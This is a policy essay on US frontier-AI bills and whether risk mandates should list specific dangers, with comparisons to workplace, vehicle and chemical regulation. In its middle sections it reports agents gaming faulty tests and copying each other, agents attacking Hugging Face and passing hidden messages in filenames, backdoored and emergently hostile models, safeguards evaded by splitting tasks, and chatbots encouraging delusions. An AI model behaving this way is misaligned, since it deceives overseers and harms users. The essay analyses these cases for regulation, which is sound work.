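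"Acceptable" means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison includes any benefit, even convenience for millions of office workers, but only harms that meet the five conditions. Lost jobs or damaged mental health would not count against the model.

The strongest power belongs to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a fresh finding. This power covers dangers that arise inside the laboratory far better than the Romney bill, whose office could step in only around a model's release. But a reported loss of control would not justify an order unless the Secretary also found a present or impending risk of mass casualties or vast property damage.

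The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A narrow definition of that risk therefore also means this rule applies in fewer cases. An agency worried about some other danger would not have to use the emergency procedure, but it would need authority under another law.

The rule on thresholds is harder to defend. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 figure and the spending and revenue figures but never lower them, even though the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set them at the level that best captures risky developers, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If algorithms keep improving at the pace MIRI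 estimated, models as capable as those the bill now covers will soon fall outside it. The bill does count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which captures some models that an older formula would have missed, but it does not count the computation a model uses while answering.

The one-way rule protects small firms from an agency that wants to expand. The sponsors could have given them the same protection with a more flexible rule that allowed reductions but let Congress veto them.

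### Warner's general standard

The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), Warner's bill, has no computation threshold and no list of conduct. It defines a frontier model as one that performs very well, or would after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The bill thus uses hazards to define which technology it covers, so it could include a small, cheap model and leave out a huge but harmless one. The definition also covers a system that combines several models, which answers one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's worries about regulating models one at a time.

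The bill would have a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, housed in the government's standards institute, decide which tasks pose a serious risk. Its members would come from the institute, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, along with outside experts, some from AI companies. The Board would develop tests for the relevant abilities and revise them periodically, so it could respond to a newly discovered danger without waiting for Congress. Neither the Romney bill nor the FRONTIER Act allows this. But the bill sets no deadline for the tests, so a company might have to guess whether the law applied to its model.

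A company whose model qualifies would have to register it and give the NSA access to it, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A company that skipped the NSA's review would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but companies would not have to follow the security guidance from the review.

The Warner bill's guidance also covers fewer dangers than the bill's definition of covered models. It addresses threats to the security of the model itself and the ways foreign actors might use it for hacking, weapons or surveillance. A model could come under the law because it endangers public health, but its reviewers would have instructions mostly about spies and hackers.

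Warner added a public incident database with a much wider reach. A safety incident is any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. This definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or list specific dangers, but reporting would be voluntary for companies and researchers.

In October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, presented a framework for risks that Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described as "catastrophic". On severity, that word puts her closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Warner, but it does not settle whether the danger must also be on a list. Without a list, "catastrophic" is still a general standard, though a demanding one. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft law to make it easier for injured people to sue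 developers. Lawsuits can address harms that no drafter thought to list, but only after somebody has suffered them.

### Three invented events

The differences in wording are easiest to see in particular cases. Suppose that each of these events involves models above the 10^26 threshold.

| Event | FRONTIER Act | Warner bill |
|---|---|---|
| A model secretly helps somebody grow a pathogen | Covered if the help was "not publicly available" | Covered, because the task poses a "serious risk" to public health |
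| A chatbot harms hundreds of users over several months | Not covered: no "single incident" and no listed conduct | Doubtful, because the harm may not come from "high levels of performance" |
| Several firms' agents together black out a power grid | Not covered: no cyberattack, listed crime or evasion | Individual models may be covered, but nobody is the "provider" of the combination |

A technician trying to grow a dangerous virus keeps failing at one step, until an AI model identifies the mistake. The technician releases the virus, eighty people become seriously ill, and nobody learns that a model was involved.

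The case meets the FRONTIER Act's requirements for the number of victims, a single incident and a biological weapon. Whether the Act covers it then depends on whether the model's help was publicly available. Every fact the model used might be in a textbook, but its diagnosis of this technician's mistake is not. The Act's exclusion for public material applies to "information", so it should not exclude tailored advice.

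The exclusion disregards what people can get from other foundation models, but the weapons clause has no such wording. Once one company has released a freely downloadable model that can give the same advice, its competitors could argue that the help is publicly available and that the clause no longer applies to them. A court might well reject this argument as contrary to the purpose of the law, but a few extra words in the clause would remove the doubt.

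In this case, secrecy may also keep the 72 hours from ever starting, because they start only when the developer has enough facts to believe that an incident has happened. The bill's main protection comes earlier, when the developer has to assess whether its model could give such help.

Warner's bill would cover the model more easily, because a model that is very good at this sort of virology performs well at a task that seriously endangers public health. This holds regardless of how many people fall ill or what is already in textbooks. The NSA would have access to the model three weeks before release, but its guidance concerns foreign actors, and the technician may live in the United States.

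**The chatbot.** A popular chatbot encourages delusions in vulnerable users. Over six months several hundred adults end up in hospital, and some die.

The harm far exceeds the threshold of 50 people, but it does not come from a single incident. A lawyer might argue that it does if the trouble began with one faulty update that reached everyone on the same day. Even then, the chatbot's behavior would also have to be on the definition's list of conduct. The chatbot was talking to its users as its developer intended, so it did not evade anyone's control. Encouraging a delusion is not a cyberattack, and it would rarely amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. To cover this event, the drafters would have to change both the single-incident requirement and the list of conduct.

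The states might not be able to fill the gap completely. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from placing new duties on AI developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a phrase with no casualty threshold. The bill preserves state laws on consumer protection and on children, but a state that required developers to report psychological harm to adults could face a challenge in court. The state would have a decent defense, because the provision's heading refers only to "frontier AI". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office also says the provision targets closely related state laws on frontier safety, and names those of California, New York and Illinois.

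Warner's general standard also fits this event badly, even though the text mentions public health. Its definition covers models that are very good at dangerous tasks. Conversation is not an obviously dangerous task, and the chatbot did harm by doing it badly. The model would qualify if the Board decided that winning people's trust or changing their beliefs is a dangerous task. The event fits the definition of a safety incident better, since a bad update materially increases the risk to users' health, but the only result would be an entry in a database, if somebody chose to report it.

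In a hypothetical power grid failure, three companies' AI agents buy and sell electricity for their customers. Each follows its instructions and stays within its permissions. On a very hot afternoon, they react to one another's trades so quickly that the grid becomes unstable and fails, and sixty people die.

This is a single incident with enough deaths, and perhaps nobody was meaningfully overseeing the agents. But none of the agents attacked a computer, committed one of the four crimes or evaded control, so the FRONTIER Act does not apply. Because several firms were involved, each developer could also argue that its own agent would have been harmless alone and so did not materially contribute. The wording "a frontier model" could still cover several models, because federal statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural.

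The duties in Warner's bill fall on a provider that brings a frontier model to market. Its phrase about systems that combine several models seems to fit this case, but no company brought this combination to market, because it formed on the grid. Each agent's model might qualify separately, and the bill would let grid operators test new models against their own systems before release. Those tests could reveal the problem if the operators tested the agents together, but the bill does not require them to.

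Hawley and Blumenthal's bill clearly covers the blackout, because a "threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure" does not require a criminal act, an escape or a single culprit. But the Energy Department would test one system at a time for its likelihood of causing such a threat, so it too could miss a danger that appears only when the agents interact.

### What drafters added after 2024

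Loss of control, which the Romney group left out in 2024, has become a standard item, and by 2026 both the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act named it. Drafters also now consider risks that arise before release. An amendment by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks to the annual defence bill, printed on GovInfo, lists AI security risks, explicitly including those that arise during development, training and testing.

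The bills do less to address slow harms. Only Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lists damage to jobs and civil liberties, and its programme could study that damage but not prevent it. The provisions that would let an official stop something still mostly don't cover harms that build up across many users or arise from interactions between several companies' products.

The bills that would give officials more power tend to cover fewer dangers. The two that would let an official halt a model, Romney's and the FRONTIER Act, cover only a closed list of dangers. The bills with wide scope would give the government information or advice to pass on, but not the power to halt a model. There are too few bills to call this more than a tendency, and the 2023 licensing plan combined broad scope with strong powers, though nobody drafted it as legislation.

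## Do failures that nobody foresaw call for an open-ended mandate?

The usual case for a broad mandate is that AI will go wrong in ways that no drafter thought of. Officials with a closed list would then have to watch a disaster they had no power to stop. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. General-purpose AI systems keep failing in new ways.
2. A list of hazards contains the dangers that people feared when they wrote it.
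3. Amending a law is slow compared with the pace of change in AI.
4. Some of the new failures cause serious harm that no other law or agency would deal with.
5. Therefore, a body with a closed list will miss harms that matter.

The conclusion depends on the premise about other laws, because a gap in one body's mandate does little damage if a court or another agency can fill it.

### How well the premises hold up

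There is good evidence that AI fails in new ways. When MIRI wrote to Romney's group in 2024, it gave the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat. The chatbot had threatened users in 2023, which Microsoft clearly neither intended nor expected. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody fully understands how these systems work, and expects people to solve the resulting problems piecemeal.

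But a new kind of failure can lead to an old kind of harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for espionage. Anderson explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the hackers got past the safeguards by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate agents. The method was unusual, but almost any list of harms would include computer espionage. Such a list therefore goes out of date more slowly than a list of the ways harm comes about.

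The claim about lists is true but incomplete, because drafters also leave out dangers they know about, as Romney's group did despite MIRI's warning about harm from the models themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares several official lists. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has four items: cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A Chinese framework includes "cognitive" and ethical risks. Chin also notes that the term "threat modelling" implies an attacker, while some AI risks have no clear attacker. This may help explain the senators' choices in 2024, because asking first what an enemy might do tends to produce a list of weapons.

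As for speed, Hawley and Blumenthal included loss of control in a bill in September 2025, seventeen months after Romney's framework, and that was only a proposal. This delay is evidence of how long Congress takes to write a first law. Amending an existing one might be quicker, especially after a disaster. But even a year could be too long. Ball estimates that an ability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within roughly twelve months, so a dangerous ability confined to a few large developers could soon be within reach of many others.

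Ball thinks a central regulator would itself adapt too slowly. Instead of a broad mandate for a government agency, he proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who opt in. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. If he is right about agencies, one with a broad mandate could act without waiting for Congress but would still adapt too slowly.

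### Estimating how much a list would miss

A regulator with a log of past incidents can put a rough number on the gap. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a type nobody has seen before:

P(new type) ≈ n₁ / N

Here n₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, and N is the total number of events. As an invented example, suppose an AI office has logged 200 incidents, which its staff have sorted into 26 types.

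| Times a type has occurred | Number of types | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| 3 to 20 times | 6 | 58 |
| More than 20 times | 3 | 120 |
| Total | 26 | 200 |

Twelve types appear only once in the log of 200 incidents, so the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 12/200, or 6 percent. That is the share of logged incidents that would have looked new to somebody who had seen only the other 199. Each of the remaining 188 has at least one other incident of the same type in the log.

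Even if legislators updated the law today to include all 26 types, about three of the next 50 incidents would still fall outside it. An older list would usually miss more, and the office could measure that gap directly. If the law's original list covers 150 of the 200 incidents, for example, it misses a quarter of them.

The method assumes that incidents are independent and that the mix of types stays the same. Neither assumption holds for AI. A log from the years when AI models only answered questions contains little information about agents that can send email and spend money. Just after developers release a new kind of system like this, the real chance of a new type of failure is probably well above the estimate.

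Incidents are not independent either, because millions of people use copies of the same model. If one faulty update adds 200 identical complaints to the log, the total rises to 400 incidents but the number of one-off types stays at twelve. The estimate then falls to 3 percent without anyone being safer.

The estimate also depends on how staff sort the incidents. If they classify eight of the twelve one-off types as "loss of control", only four one-off types remain and the estimate drops from 6 percent to 2 percent. The formula ignores severity, so a harmless incident counts as much as a catastrophe.

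The office could use only its latest incidents, which would better reflect current technology, but the estimate would be less reliable. With six one-off types among the last 30 incidents, the estimate is 20 percent. Two more or two fewer one-off types would move it to 27 or 13 percent. The method is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. If the estimate stays high for several years under the same sorting rules, the list probably needs to be longer or looser.

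### The list of April 2024 and what happened next

Since April 2024, researchers and courts have dealt with three kinds of failure that are a useful test of the Romney group's list of four threats (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear).

In a study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way. The researchers found the effect by chance and were surprised by it, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

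The size of the effect depends on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers. The better guide is its rate on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, which was 6 percent.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of twelve open models, both very large, showed it consistently. Stopping early prevented the problem in five of the seven affected training runs, while the model kept at least 90 percent of the skill it was learning. But data other than insecure code can also cause the problem. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London got higher rates by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even extreme sports.

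Officials working from the April 2024 list could have asked whether the flawed code itself posed a cyber threat, but general hostility towards people is not on the list. Under any mandate, a check before release might also come too early, because a customer can do this sort of training afterwards.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at sixteen, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his suicide coach (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). More suits followed that November. In one, a 48-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness claimed that ChatGPT had been a useful tool for more than two years before it drew him into delusions (Fortune, 2025). A document from the Iowa Attorney General links flattering and delusional chatbot answers to poisonings and to hospital admissions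 for psychosis, including among people who had not seemed vulnerable.

In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI separately on the same day. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. These are still allegations, but if they are even partly true, the harm is serious and falls well outside all four threats. The other concerns in the senators' letter do not include damage to users' mental health either.

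*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 AI agents, on cheating that spreads between agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected every correct solution. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

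Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted it, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

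The effect has limits. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Early, honest warnings also worked quite well. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results may not carry over to other work.

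Something similar has happened outside the laboratory, however. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test and left one another messages in filenames. One reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and was using models with weakened refusals, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary use. But Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers later found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the board to communicate.

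The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a cyber threat, so officials with the April 2024 list could have acted on it. But they would have struggled to require tests for one of its likely causes, the spread of cheating among agents, because that would not count as a cyber threat.

These three cases were chosen because they are awkward for a list of threats, so they cannot show how often such a list fails. A fair count would also include cases the list covers easily, such as the hackers who used Claude. Not all three were surprises, either. Researchers had warned in 2025 that groups of agents might develop dangerous goals that no single agent had, and the families and states suing OpenAI insist that the harm was foreseeable. Emergent misalignment is the best example of a real surprise, and it is the only one of the three with no known victims.

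### Finding the danger in the first place

An open mandate lets officials act on a new danger but does not help them detect it. If a regulator with authority over any hazard had tested the main model in Vaid's study in the usual way, one agent at a time, it would have seen a cheating rate of 7 percent and had no reason to expect 94 percent. Anderson notes that almost none of the safety reports that companies publish with their models include tests of agents in groups. Betley and colleagues also trained a version of their model that became hostile only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's text. A tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

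Detecting a danger depends on skilled staff, money and access to models, and a threat-specific body can have all of these. But an oversight body often learns of a danger from outsiders, such as a university or a grieving family, and its response then depends heavily on what its mandate permits. A regulator that read Vaid's paper might want every developer to test its agents in groups. The office in Romney's bill could have required this only by tying it to one of the bill's five listed risks.

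Unforeseen failures are therefore a stronger argument for a broad power to investigate and order tests than for a broad power to halt a product. An unnecessary ban does much more damage than an unnecessary test, which takes some of a company's time and money. Officials are also most likely to impose an unnecessary ban when a danger is new and they understand it least.

Some campaigners want government to have both skill and authority. In September 2026, twenty organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to Senate leaders in response to the summer's incidents. They asked for binding safety standards set by government and compulsory independent audits, and did not limit either to a list of hazards. Of the two, the audits would help with detection.

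### Would one broad category be enough?

A defender of lists can reply that most new AI failures are cases of an AI system doing what nobody wanted. If so, the list can stay closed once it includes loss of control. By a rough count, that item would cover two of the three failures. The attack on Hugging Face fits easily, and a model that turns hostile after routine training fits if the definition is broad, but the chatbot cases still don't fit.

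But "loss of control" has to be a very wide category to cover failures that nobody foresaw. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) drew on 130 publications to collect twelve scenarios described as loss of control, and it sorted such events into three degrees. "Deviation" means some harm or inconvenience below the level of a national emergency, "bounded" means great damage that people can still contain at a cost, and "strict" means human extinction. Vaid's cheating programmers would count as deviation at most.

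Apollo Research warned that treating the three degrees alike could lead governments to overreact to small failures and prepare too little for large ones. A drafter can avoid this by attaching different powers to each degree, perhaps a report for a deviation and an emergency order for anything worse. But officials then have to decide how bad a new failure is, often before its effects are clear, which gives them much of the discretion that a closed list was supposed to prevent.

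### What the courts can cover

Existing law may already deal with some of what a list leaves out. The eight states that sued OpenAI did so under their consumer protection laws, without needing a new AI statute. The same approach had recently worked against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to settle claims by nearly every state by paying $18 billion and adding child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a judge let most of a family's claims go ahead and rejected the argument that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output.

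These laws can also cover more than one might expect. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states' main accusation, though, is that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful. That accusation works best against a company that has promised safety, and a competitor that sold the same product without such promises might be harder to sue.

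Lawsuits are also slow. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026, more than fifteen months after the Raines sued, that families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. Ball's plan would also limit lawsuits by protecting certified developers from some of the claims.

A deeper problem with relying on the courts for unforeseen failures is that negligence law generally covers only foreseeable kinds of harm. This is why one of the November 2025 suits calls a teenager's death the "foreseeable consequence" of rushed safety testing. The families have a better chance of winning if the danger was obvious. If a failure surprised everyone, its first victims may get nothing, although later ones could argue that the company by then had warning. So the courts are a reasonable backstop for dangers that legislators knew about and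 left out, but a poor one for unforeseen dangers, which are central to the argument for a broad mandate.

### Preparing for everything

A body that has to watch for every danger may also be poorly prepared for each one, because preparation often takes specific expertise. Checking whether a model can help somebody grow a virus takes biologists, and checking whether it can break into a power station takes security engineers. An office with 100 testers can put 25 on each of four threats, but only five on each of twenty. A short list that includes bioweapons also ensures that somebody works on them in years when the news is mostly about chatbots.

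This is a drawback, but an office with a broad mandate need not divide its staff equally among threats. The head of an office with 100 testers could assign 80 to the four worst threats and 20 to look for new ones. The law could require such a split.

Some precautions also work without anyone knowing what will go wrong. Apollo Research recommends looking at where a system is used, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do, then cutting its permissions to the minimum the task requires. An agent that cannot reach outside servers cannot attack them, whatever its reasons for trying. Emergency plans and a tested shutdown procedure also help with unforeseen failures. These precautions would have done less for the people in the chatbot suits, because a chatbot can do that kind of harm with no permissions beyond talking to its user.

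## How have duties that name no specific danger worked in other fields?

Congress has long written safety laws that don't list specific dangers. In 1966 it gave federal officials power over any vehicle defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A 1970 law requires employers to keep workplaces free of serious hazards, and a 1976 law put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk. The results have been very uneven. Officials now apply the vehicle law to driverless taxis, which its drafters had no reason to think about, but the EPA spent ten years on an asbestos ban and a court then struck down most of it.

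### Workplaces: the general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces detailed standards on matters such as ladders, noise and toxic dust. For hazards without a standard, it uses the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to rid their workplaces of any "recognized hazards" that kill or seriously injure employees, or are likely to. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* gives violence against health workers and heat as current examples. OSHA has also applied the clause to much more unusual dangers. It cited SeaWorld in Florida after a killer whale killed a trainer there in 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014.

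An employer who disputes a citation can take it to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent panel. A 2019 ruling, OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc*, sets out what the government has to prove:

1. Something about the workplace or the work was hazardous.
2. The company, or others in its trade, recognised the danger.
3. The danger was killing or seriously injuring people, or was likely to.
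4. The company had a workable way to remove the danger or substantially reduce it.

The government must also show that the employer knew about the condition, or could have found out with reasonable diligence.

The case began on 1 August 2012, when a 60-year-old temporary worker started his first day with a roofing company in Ohio. The foreman gave him the lightest job, pushing old roofing off the edge into a dumpster. It was about 72°F (22°C) when he started at 6:30 a.m. and about 82°F (28°C) when he collapsed shortly before noon. His body temperature had reached 105.4°F (40.8°C), and he died three weeks later of complications from heat stroke. OSHA cited the company for exposing its crew to excessive heat.

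A judge upheld the citation, but the commission threw it out by two votes to one. The weather reached only the lowest of four warning levels on the National Weather Service's heat chart, and for no more than two of the crew's five hours. The majority did not think this was a significant risk. They also refused to infer a hazard from the death itself, since the man had congestive heart failure and other conditions that his employer did not know about and could not legally ask about. Finally, the company already provided water, shade, breaks and lighter work for newcomers, and the government had not specified what more it should have done.

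Heather MacDougall, the commission's chairman, added an objection that applies generally to duties that name no specific hazard. She called "excessive heat" a "moving target" that gave employers no fair notice of what they had to prevent. The complaint is reasonable, because a roofer cannot tell from the clause at what temperature to stop work. A specific heat standard would solve the problem, but OSHA did not propose one until 2024, although the government's own researchers had recommended one in 1972.

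Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners* reported that some experts thought the ruling depended on its unusual facts, and that the commission had not ruled out using the clause against heat hazards. Four days later, the commission upheld a citation against another employer, Integra Health Management. A client with a history of violence had stabbed an Integra worker to death during a home visit. She had written in her notes from an earlier visit that she was uncomfortable being alone with him, so the company could hardly argue that the danger was unknown.

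The clause is therefore useful against hazards that no rule covers but that people in the industry already know about, and much weaker against dangers that are new to everyone. The word "recognized" sets a stricter test than "foreseeable" in the FRONTIER Act, because people can often foresee a kind of harm before anyone in an industry has recognised it.

### Vehicles: recalls for an unreasonable risk

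The 1966 vehicle law aims to protect the public from "unreasonable risk of accidents" due to a vehicle's design, construction or performance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which enforces the law, writes specific standards for parts such as brakes and mirrors, but it can also order a recall for a dangerous defect that breaches no standard.

NHTSA (2016) explained in a non-binding bulletin how courts have interpreted this power. A vehicle has a defect if it suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, which includes ordinary abuse by careless owners. "Significant" means only more than a trivial number. The government does not have to explain why a part fails, because a record of failures can be enough. If it does know the cause, it does not have to wait for failures. The risk must also be unreasonable, but for a serious hazard such as an engine fire,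 even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries meets that test.

NHTSA's burden is far lighter than OSHA's, because it can build its whole case on what has already gone wrong, while the commission would not treat a death as proof of a hazard. The manufacturer then has to find the remedy. The government can still lose. In 1988 it failed to force a recall of General Motors' X-cars, which it said tended to skid when braking, partly because it had not shown that they skidded more often than comparable cars.

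The 2016 bulletin also declared that software counts as vehicle equipment, so NHTSA could apply the old law to automated driving without asking Congress for a new one. NHTSA's largest use of this power concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. The problem was that drivers stopped paying attention, which could happen without anything in the car breaking. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

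Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, after NHTSA raised concerns in meetings that began on 16 October, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of them, nearly 99 percent, received the remedy. That completion rate does not show that the remedy works, and in 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's changes were adequate.

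### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has filed at least six recalls since May 2025, none of which required a new federal law.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Problem | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | New software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past stopped school buses | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into floodwater | Changes to operations on the day of the incident |
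| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | New software and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips; permanent fix still in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | New software |

The school bus problem, which came from two sensible features combining, is a good example of a failure that no drafter would have listed. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car would now stop for a school bus, classify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

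The first known case occurred on 22 September 2025. The next month, NHTSA opened an investigation based on a single incident, in which a Waymo car had driven around a school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA (2025) reasoned that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably already happened. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Although nobody had been hurt, it then decided on a recall after comparing its record with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

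The speed is impressive, but it is uncertain how much credit the law deserves. Waymo was monitoring its own cars and had finished the update more than three weeks before it filed the recall. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that on 24 November an NHTSA official was still asking, not ordering, the company to say whether it would keep its cars off the road around school pick-up and drop-off times in Austin. The threat of an order probably influences companies even when the agency never issues one. The recall also put the defect and the remedy on the public record, where officials could check them.

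In November, NHTSA asked whether Waymo's 2025 update had worked at all, since most of the known school bus violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA's inquiry began almost a year after Waymo had finished updating its cars. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, is looking into further school bus incidents in Austin in January 2026.

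The freeway recalls followed a similar course. Six cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven more did so around San Francisco on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November.

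California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed the two November recalls, one of which followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The state's standard was as general as the federal one, but California also requires driverless cars to have a permit, so it could withdraw permission without waiting for Waymo to find a remedy.

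NHTSA's specific standards have worked less well for new designs. In September 2026 Tesla started a taxi service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. The company certified that the car meets all applicable federal standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit that will consider how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable. The agency's general power over defects covers the Cybercab whatever the audit finds.

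### Chemicals: the burden of proof

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 looked at least as broad as the vehicle law. The EPA could restrict or ban a chemical if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". The Act did not limit this power to particular diseases or chemicals, although pesticides, drugs and some other products came under separate laws.

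However, Congress required the EPA to weigh a chemical's risks against its benefits, consider substitutes and the effect on the economy, and choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection. If a company sued, judges would require substantial evidence in the agency's record, a more demanding test than they apply to most regulations.

The agency also had trouble getting the evidence. To make a company test a chemical, it generally had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people were exposed to a lot of it, so it often needed some data before it could require more. Makers of new chemicals had to notify the EPA before starting production, but they did not have to run safety tests first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that only about 15 percent of these notices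 included health or safety test data.

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had required testing of fewer than 200 of them and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. One of the five was PCBs, toxic oils used in electrical equipment, which Congress had ordered banned by name in the 1976 Act rather than leaving them to the Act's general standard.

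Asbestos should have been an easy case for the general standard, because scientists had known for decades that it causes cancer. The EPA spent ten years preparing a rule, and in 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million. Even on the least favourable figures, the rule would cost about $5.4 million per life saved.

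The average hid large differences between products. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court noted that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over thirteen years at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. The judges also faulted the EPA for comparing a ban mainly with doing nothing. Because the law required the least burdensome option, they said, the agency should have assessed milder measures, such as warning labels, and shown why each was inadequate. They struck down most of the rule.

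The court had a good point about pipe, but its reading of "least burdensome" made the Act very hard to use. A regulator that had to estimate the costs of every milder option for every product could spend years on a single chemical and still lose in court. The EPA completed no other restrictions on existing chemicals under this power before Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

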